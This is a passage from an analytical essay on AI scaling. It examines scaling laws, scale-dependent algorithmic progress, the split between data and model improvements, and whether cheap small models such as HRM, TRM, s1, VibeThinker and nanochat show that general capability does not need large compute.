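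Researchers could test METR's hypothesis by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens and recalculating the index. Better use of long reasoning would then matter much less. If the hypothesis is right, the scores of OpenAI's models should be nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 and rise sharply in 2026, as expected from the loss series.

### Whether the gains are general

Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined dozens of models' scores on standard benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and within each family of models it rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This result is the best reason to treat general capability as one quantity.

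The common factor partly reflects which models are included. A group with both very small and very large models will show a strong common factor, because the large ones are better at nearly everything. Among frontier models of similar size, the remaining 20% matters more, and two models with the same ECI can be good at quite different things.

Pretraining may also improve a wider range of abilities than reinforcement learning does. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, while the reasoning model o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics but weak on factual questions. That weakness is partly due to o3-mini's small size. Still, predicting a large body of text draws on many kinds of knowledge, while reinforcement learning works best on tasks with a reliable checker.

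Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence of this in four measures of capability. Progress was two to three times as fast for reasoning models on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. It did not speed up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not trained for such conditions. It also warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration might not show up in them.

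The evidence supports the claim that models improve across many fields, but not that they improve equally in all of them. Predicting a model's ability in law or nursing from the ECI requires assuming that those fields benefit about as much as mathematics and code, and nobody has shown that for the gains from reinforcement learning.

### A version of the claim that could fail

Critics object that believers in scaling keep changing its definition. In 2020, scaling meant larger models and more text. After larger models disappointed people in 2024, it also meant reinforcement learning, then longer thinking time, and sometimes large teams of agents. Nearly every improvement in AI uses more compute somewhere. If each new use of compute counts as scaling, no result could show that scaling has stopped working.

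The objection is right about the loose version of the claim, that more compute, used in some way that somebody may yet discover, will produce more capable AI. Almost no result could refute that. Individual scaling laws make more specific predictions. The ScaleRL curve, for example, predicts that a given recipe will stop improving near a particular score, and a run that levelled off much earlier would refute its forecast. Reinforcement learning can succeed where pretraining has failed, or the reverse, so each needs its own curve and its own record of predictions. If a forecast about pretraining fails, a gain from longer thinking doesn't make it correct.

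A testable claim about general capability could be that, with the same training recipe and limit on thinking tokens, a model trained with ten times the compute will score higher on most of a varied set of benchmarks, by more than the measurement error. Before training, the experimenter has to choose the benchmarks and fix how compute is divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The benchmarks must exclude any that smaller models have already saturated and include tasks that have no automatic checker and that the developer did not train for.

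Several results would count against the claim. Loss might fall as predicted while most scores stayed the same, which would break the link between prediction and ability. Scores might rise only in mathematics and code, in which case scale would still help, but not generally. Or the larger model might do better only when allowed to think for longer, which would mean the extra training had little effect by itself. A failure over one tenfold increase might be bad luck on tasks that improve abruptly, but the same failure over two or three such increases would be hard to explain that way.

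GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to such a test among large commercial models. It used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, without extended reasoning, and scored about 11 points higher on the ECI. But OpenAI also changed the training recipe in the two years between the models, and some of the gain came from those changes.

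## Better methods told apart from returns to scale

GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4 in both compute and recipe, and most comparisons between models mix the two in the same way. A developer can lower a model's reducible loss by three routes:

- Spend more compute on the same recipe. The model moves along its scaling curve.
- Find a recipe that lowers reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale. This is a level shift. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the new line lies below the old one and parallel to it.
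- Find a recipe whose loss falls faster as compute grows. The slope changes, so the benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses.

If the reducible loss is kC^(−a), where C is compute, a level shift lowers k and a change of slope changes a. Researchers usually express a level shift as the compute it saves. If a new recipe lowers k to k′, the old recipe needs (k/k′)^(1/a) times as much compute to reach the same loss. With an exponent of 0.15, the old recipe needs about twice as much compute to match a new one that cuts the reducible loss by only 10%, and this factor is the same at every level of compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it a compute multiplier in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

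A comparison at one scale can't separate a level shift from a change of slope. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute. Its recipe is clearly better, but the result doesn't show whether the two recipes' scaling curves are parallel. OpenAI's loss series, which Cotra and Denain analysed, combines all three effects. The same problem affects capability scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that progress consists of level shifts, because there were too few frontier models with very different amounts of compute to test the alternative.

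### Why better methods usually make scale more valuable

A scaling law applies to a fixed recipe, so a better recipe doesn't contradict it and has its own curve. If the new curve differs from the old one only by a level shift, a tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by the same percentage as before, but every level of performance takes less compute to reach.

Amodei gives an invented example in which a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of some coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. A twofold compute multiplier halves both costs. Going from 40% to 60% then costs an extra $45 million instead of $90 million, so a company that found the step too expensive may now take it. Amodei argues that companies respond to better methods by spending more on training, because more intelligent models are worth so much to them.

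That conclusion depends on demand. A firm that only needs the 40% model would train it for $5 million and keep the savings. Amodei also has an interest in the value of compute, since Anthropic sells frontier models and the essay argues for export controls on chips. But the record mostly fits the argument, because frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 while methods were improving quickly. Anthropic is a partial exception. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, so it did not put all of its savings into larger final runs.

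Amodei was responding to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to leading US models at a lower cost. He guessed that methods were improving about fourfold a year and assumed that DeepSeek-V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute. Together, these estimates would make it normal for DeepSeek-V3 to cost an eighth as much as a US model from a year earlier. If so, a cheap model like this continues an existing trend in methods and is not evidence against returns to scale.

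### When two curves cross

A recipe can be better at small scale and worse at large scale. Suppose recipe A has a reducible loss of C^(−0.15) and recipe B has one of 0.8·C^(−0.12), where C is compute in units of 10¹⁹ FLOP. B's loss is lower at C = 1 but falls more slowly as compute grows.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, recipe A | Reducible loss, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.000 | 0.800 |
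| 10²¹ | 0.501 | 0.460 |
| 10²² | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| 10²³ | 0.251 | 0.265 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.126 | 0.152 |

The losses are equal when C^0.03 = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so C = 1.25^(1/0.03), or about 1,700 units. The curves cross near 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, A would need 4.4 times as much compute to match B, while at 10²⁵ FLOP, B would need 4.9 times as much to match A.

Both recipes follow a scaling law throughout, but someone who tested them only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would choose the wrong one for a large run. Adding a few smaller runs would show that B's lead shrinks, from 30% at 10¹⁷ FLOP to 20% at 10¹⁹, but would not accurately locate the point where the curves cross. If the exponents differed by 0.02 instead of 0.03, the curves would cross at 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and with a difference of 0.04 they would cross at 2.6 × 10²¹.

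A compute multiplier therefore means little without the scale at which researchers measured it. For example, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that one new architecture is about 1.34 times as efficient as a plain transformer near 10²⁰ FLOP.

Some real improvements behave like recipe B. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that newer optimizers (the procedures that update a model's parameters during training) have a real advantage at moderate scale, but that it shrinks as models grow, possibly to nothing.

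Data filtering provides a clearer case. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst models when compute was low, but the best when there was enough compute and the models had at least 330 million parameters. Training on a small filtered set means repeating it many times, while a large model can still learn something from poor text. Even web pages with their words in random order helped the larger models.

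Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on the full collection of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on the data kept by one widely used filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute of a current frontier run. Filtering should therefore still help frontier developers, though less than it helps small ones. An earlier study of image–text models, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), found the same pattern, with the strictest filter performing best at low compute and losing its advantage as compute grew.

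Filtering can also be used to change a slope deliberately. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed text about a topic they wanted the model not to learn. Loss on that topic then fell more slowly with compute, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale.

### How much past progress depended on scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on 231 models to estimate how fast methods had improved. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of about 22,000 times. In the paper's preferred formula, this progress is a steady shift in level that leaves the scaling exponents unchanged, but formulas with changing exponents fitted the data about as well.

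Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the same gain by experiment. They first took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. If their separate effects had multiplied, a modern transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but the measured figure was 1.33.

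The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, reads text one token at a time and was a leading design for language models before the transformer. Reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at the lower loss of 2.5. Early and modern transformers had almost the same exponent, so the changes between them amounted to a level shift.

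Finally, the team calculated the benefit of dividing compute according to the Chinchilla rule instead of the 2020 rule, and took an estimate for mixtures of experts from other studies. The table gives the extrapolated gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | yes |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 times | yes |
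| All other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 times | no |
| Total | about 3,360 times | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. Small developers gained much less from the same ideas. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that a decade of better hardware would give under Moore's law. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is less than three minutes of training on a gaming card. The fitted curves imply that the transformer is a few hundred times as efficient as the LSTM for a week of training on the same card, so a serious hobbyist's gain falls between the two extremes.

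Gundlach and colleagues add that a method with a modest effect at small scale might be transformative at large scale, and that a developer without much compute would have no way to find out.

The figure of 88% is uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves held to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger would give a total gain from 485 to 35,860 times. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Uneven tuning can change a fitted exponent, as the corrections to the 2020 scaling law showed.

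The scale-dependent share could also be higher than 88%, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured how the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so that finding is much firmer than any of these totals.

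Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer another explanation for the pattern. Companies were enlarging their training runs, so researchers looked for methods that worked well in large runs. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have found more methods that help small runs. If this explanation is right, the pattern reflects what researchers were looking for and doesn't show a limit on what small developers can achieve.

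In support of this view, Cunningham and colleagues report in the same paper that better methods cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the transformer was already in use in 2019. Because the figure measures time, it may include gains from software that does the same arithmetic faster. Even so, people who worked hard on small training runs made them far more efficient.

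### Choosing a baseline

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher who studies how quickly AI could advance, asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could keep speeding up progress while compute stayed fixed. Past rates of progress would be a misleading guide if much of the gain appeared only because compute was growing. Davidson argues that the importance of this scale dependence varies with how one measures progress.

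Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company can compare the two training recipes at either scale.

| Scale of the comparison | Compute used by the 2026 recipe | Compute the 2025 recipe would need to match it | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 times |
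| 2025 | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 times |

The comparison at 2025 scale is the relevant one if compute stays fixed. The two results are close because compute only tripled between the models. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over short periods like this, and concludes that scale dependence probably inflates their estimates only slightly. The companies' calculations are private, and Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to check this guess.

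Gundlach and colleagues give scaling exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows as about the 0.39 power of its compute. Tripling the compute multiplies the advantage by 1.5, and increasing it a millionfold multiplies the advantage by about 200. A slope change this large would therefore add little to a comparison over one year, but it would dominate one over a decade.

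Measuring progress against a recent baseline credits the benefit of a steep scaling curve to compute instead of methods. Once every laboratory uses transformers, their growing advantage over LSTMs counts as a return to compute. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of growing models improves in efficiency by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, so a claim that methods now matter more than compute, or the reverse, is incomplete without a baseline.

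### Data or models

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, which may have mattered more than changes in architecture. Patel and Han (2026) tested both in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to far larger and more carefully filtered ones. They trained combinations of these recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

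Because the training text varied, the two compared their models by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, instead of by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of improvements in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives the equivalent of about 44 times the compute, or 1.9 times a year. Data account for about two-thirds of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

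Patel and Han themselves doubt that the split holds for large models. Poor text harms a small model more because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb much more text. They also argue that much research on models has removed obstacles that arise only in large runs, such as unstable training or a shortage of memory, and that this research would hardly help a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. It greatly benefits large models but has little effect on small ones.

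The limited supply of filtered text is another reason to expect a different split. Mohri and colleagues note that one strictly filtered version of Common Crawl contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need nearly five passes over that text, only slightly more than a developer can make with almost no loss in performance. At 200 tokens per parameter, it would need about 15, and much of the repetition would be wasted. To avoid this, a developer would have to loosen the filter and give up part of the gain from filtering.

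These arguments suggest that at the frontier, filtering matters less and model design more than the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 implies, but they don't show that data in general matter less there. Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Frontier developers also use synthetic text, which Patel and Han did not test. The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured data, because the makers of recent collections chose text partly for its effect on test scores. Repeating the experiment at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP would show whether the ratio rises or falls with compute.

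### Small models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker draws a more sceptical conclusion from the progress of small models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. A later essay by Hooker, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. It notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker also found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models.

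The comparisons are accurate, but the models differ in much more than size. Their published parameter and token counts give these estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

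Llama 3 8B is much smaller than BLOOM but took nearly twice as much compute to train. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* points out that training small models on more text increases compute without increasing parameter counts. Some small models also get part of their ability from distillation from larger ones.

Falcon 180B is a better example for Hooker, because it used about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and still did worse. The newer recipe and data must have made up for at least that fivefold difference. That is a large gain for models released less than a year apart, though Falcon may have been weak for its size. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, two years of better methods would match an eightfold increase in compute. Small models would then regularly overtake larger ones from two years earlier, even if the slope of the scaling curve never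 changed.

Leaderboards also favour small models because many more people can afford to train or adapt one. The best of many small entries therefore competes with a few large ones, some of them poorly trained.

A fairer test compares models of different sizes from one family. By Meta's figures, Llama 2 scored 45.7% on MMLU with 7 billion parameters and 69.7% with 70 billion, while Llama 3 scored 66.6% with 8 billion and 79.5% with 70 billion. The gap fell from 24 points to 13, mostly because both models moved closer to the maximum score. The larger Llama 2 model made 44% fewer errors than the smaller one, and the larger Llama 3 model made 39% fewer, with a slightly smaller difference in size. One family and one benchmark can't settle the question, but they show how the small models of 2024 could beat the large models of 2022 while larger models kept nearly all of their advantage over smaller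 ones trained in the same way.

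## What a single small system can show

The argument against scaling usually rests on a more striking case than Llama 3 8B, in which one person or a small group builds a tiny network or a cheap model that beats a system thousands of times larger on a hard test. People then conclude that general capability does not need scale. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a Samsung researcher who built one such network, called the supposed need for massive models "a trap", according to VentureBeat. In *Want to build your own chatbot for $100*, published in Fortune, Goldman (2025) drew a similar lesson from a chatbot that costs about $100 to train.

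The argument is logically strong in one respect. If a task supposedly requires a large system, one small system that does it refutes the claim, however many large systems also succeed. But the conclusion about general capability needs four premises:

1. The system's whole cost was small, including the cost of whatever its developer built on.
2. The test measures general capability.
3. The two systems differ only in scale.
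4. The small system's method would not itself gain from more compute.

The first premise alone shows that a particular score doesn't require a large budget. If the second is false, the result may concern only one narrow skill. If the third is false, the small system may have outperformed larger ones because of a better recipe. If the fourth is false, a larger version of the small system would do better, so scale would matter as much as before.

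### Networks trained for puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three input grids, each paired with the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new input. The test is meant to measure how well a system learns something new, so a high score from a tiny network attracts attention.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known such network, HRM, which has 27 million parameters in two modules. The fast module updates its internal state several times, then the slow one updates once, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop feeds the result back into the network for up to 16 rounds of revision, and training corrects the answer after each round. HRM outputs a whole grid at once and writes no reasoning in words. Its developers trained it without pretraining,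 on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which alternates between revising a scratchpad and revising a draft answer. The table gives the paper's scores as percentages. The plain network makes only one pass.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
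|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | unpublished | 34.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 | – | – |

A TRM variant without attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare tokens, reached 87.4% on Sudoku but failed every maze. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) continues in this direction with a puzzle network of only 2 million parameters.

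HRM's result was real. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, ran HRM on hidden puzzles, and it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The run cost $148.50, including training. TRM's ARC-AGI experiments took about three days on four H100 data-centre chips, or about $580 at $2 per chip-hour. Neither network started from a larger model, so the premise that they cost little is largely correct.

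But a parameter count makes these systems look smaller than they are. If TRM's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take a gaming card eleven weeks. The network also reuses its parameters. For each answer, it runs its two layers 21 times in each of 16 rounds, on a grid of up to 900 cells. It repeats this for up to 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle, then takes a vote. That comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per puzzle, as much as a 70-billion-parameter language model uses to write 30,000 tokens. TRM also learns a separate list of 512 numbers for every altered version of every puzzle. With 960 puzzles, that is up to 490 million learned numbers on top of the network's 7 million.

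The premise about general capability fails more clearly. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code and is not given the worked examples when it answers. It has to learn the rule behind each code during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose examples it hasn't trained on. ARC Prize removed 560 other puzzles from the training data and retrained HRM on only the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the ability came from learning those particular puzzles.

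This is not cheating, because HRM never trained on the answers to the test questions, and solving the puzzles requires learning a rule from a few examples. But its score is weaker evidence of general ability than a language model's score would be. A language model that does well on ARC-AGI can usually also write code and answer questions about history, whereas HRM cannot read a sentence.

HRM also differs from o3-mini in training data, training objective and form of input, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. ARC Prize made a fairer comparison by putting an ordinary transformer of the same size through HRM's training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites several later analyses that also question the value of HRM's hierarchy. The outer loop mattered much more than the hierarchy. One round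 of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop uses more compute with the same number of parameters, so HRM's success is evidence that compute helps.

It is less clear whether larger versions of these networks would perform better. On Sudoku, a four-layer version of TRM with about the same effective depth scored 79.5%, against 87.4% for the two-layer version. *Mela* (2026) reads this as a possible limit on how far the method scales. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes it to overfitting on only 1,000 training puzzles, and says that choosing the right size for these networks will require scaling laws. HRM's results support the overfitting explanation, because its developers report nearly perfect Sudoku accuracy after training on the full set of almost four million puzzles, compared with 55% after training on 1,000.

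Other kinds of data give mixed results. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) tested six domains and found that larger blocks and extra computation at test time help in only some of them. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the largest recursive language model, with 404 million parameters, performed best. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) compared a recursive model with a larger plain transformer of the same effective depth. At its best, the larger model wrote better code, and the recursive model's remaining advantage was that it overfitted less.

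### Small language models built on larger ones

Small language models come closer to a test of general capability, because they can attempt any task someone can put into words. It is harder to show that they took little compute to make, because most start from a base model that someone else pretrained, and many learn from text written by a stronger teacher model. A system's embodied compute is all the compute that went into making it, including the compute used to train its base model and its teachers.

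In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. They also controlled how long the model thought by forcing it to stop at a limit or adding the word "Wait" when it tried to finish early. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which costs about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. But according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the worked reasoning came from Google's Gemini, and a later version used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

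A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning only brought out reasoning ability already latent in the pretrained weights. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so pretraining the base model took up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 350,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

DeepSeek used the same approach on a larger scale in January 2025. It fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek-R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives the fine-tuned Qwen models' scores on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition.

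| Parameters of the distilled model | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% |

The same training data helped larger student models more, which is evidence against the premise that the method does not benefit from scale. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, and that model scored only 47%. The company concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

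Better training can still make a small model much more capable. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Its developers first fine-tuned the model to produce many different solutions, then used reinforcement learning to favour the correct ones, concentrating on problems the model solved about half the time. The base model had scored 6.7% on AIME 2024. After training that cost $7,800, VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3%, slightly above the original DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%.

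The next version, from June 2026, has 3 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, report these scores:

| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2% | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2% | 82.4% | 91.9% |

The developers say that VibeThinker does not match leading general systems overall. They suggest that reasoning with checkable answers can fit into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. The scores fit this idea but don't isolate the effect of size. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger and scored 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond but 84.0% on AIME 2026. Part of VibeThinker's weakness in science may therefore come from its specialised training.

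The most ambitious case from 2026 is *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted HRM to language and trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch for $1,472. The table compares it with four open models and gives training compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 1 | 60.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 59.6% | 38.4% |
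| Llama 3.2 3B | 162 | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 252 | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 432 | 64.5% | 53.0% |

HRM-Text trained only on questions and answers, and only the answers counted towards its loss. The other models trained mostly on ordinary text, so HRM-Text's training was much closer in form to the tests. In the developers' own comparison, a plain transformer with the same data, objective and training compute scored 75.1% on GSM8K, about the same as Olmo 3. The data and objective therefore explain more of the saving than the new architecture does.

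The data also depend on compute used elsewhere. They include encyclopedia articles that a model rewrote and several collections of synthetic solutions. One of these collections, OpenMathInstruct-2, contains solutions written by Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The following estimates assume that chips run at 40% of peak speed and, where only the cost is known, that a chip-hour costs $2.

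| System | Developer's own training (FLOP) | Base model (FLOP) | Known teacher (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Gemini, unpublished |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | up to 6 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²³ | not named |
| HRM-Text 1B | 10²¹ | none | 3.8 × 10²⁵, for part of the data |

The argument against scaling requires evidence that a small model built on Qwen2.5 could have gained its ability without the resources used to train Qwen2.5. Dividing those resources among the thousands of models that share them doesn't provide that evidence, even though each model's share is tiny. It is the right way to count for a developer with a budget, who can download the base model for free.

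Embodied compute can still overstate how much compute an ability requires. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80% on AIME 2024 and s1 scored 57%, although VibeThinker's base model took about a twentieth as much compute to train as s1's. Nobody knows how well HRM-Text would do with solutions from a much weaker teacher. Its developers could find out by replacing the synthetic data with text written by people.

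HRM-Text also improves with scale. Going from 0.6 billion to 1 billion parameters, with about twice the compute, raised its GSM8K score from 78.4% to 84.5%. *HRM MoE* describes a mixture-of-experts version with 5.4 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. This version raised the score on a harder mathematics test from 55% to about 60% with the same data. The HRM-Text paper presents its method as a complement to scaling laws.

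### Old capabilities at lower cost

Some projects aim for a capability that large companies reached years ago. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat in October 2025 as a compact program for training a small chatbot from start to finish. Its users now compete to train a model that matches GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines results from 22 tests, as quickly as possible.

According to Karpathy's figures, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 in a week on 32 chips, for about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat passed GPT-2's score in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. According to RepoPilot, the record was down to 1.65 hours by 14 March, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

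*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy's account of the project, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data. The January run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 25 times less than GPT-2's 10²¹ or so. The price per FLOP must have fallen by about the same factor to account for the rest of the cost reduction. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that in a related contest to reach a fixed target loss, nearly all of the time saved between 2024 and 2026 came from using fewer operations.

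These runs are a better example of a low-cost system than a fine-tuned Qwen model, since they start from random parameters. But the price of the final run doesn't include the cost of finding its settings. Prime Intellect let AI agents look for improvements in one version of the contest. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips to cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. At $3 an hour, that search cost about $42,000, almost exactly the price of the original GPT-2.

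The comparison with GPT-2 also varies nearly everything except the target score, and larger models can use many of the same improvements. According to a nanochat guide hosted by Mintlify, an improvement must work across models of different depths to count. Spending more also helps within nanochat. Karpathy's first release had versions costing about $100 and $300, and only the $300 version matched GPT-2.

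### Assistants built around a frontier model

Many impressive personal systems contain no trained model of their own. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's computer and can handle email and files, but usually sends its requests to a commercial model. Some hobbyists build what they call cognitive architectures, programs with separate parts for memory, planning and self-criticism. If each part works by prompting Claude or GPT, the program is a harness, and most of its ability comes from the model.

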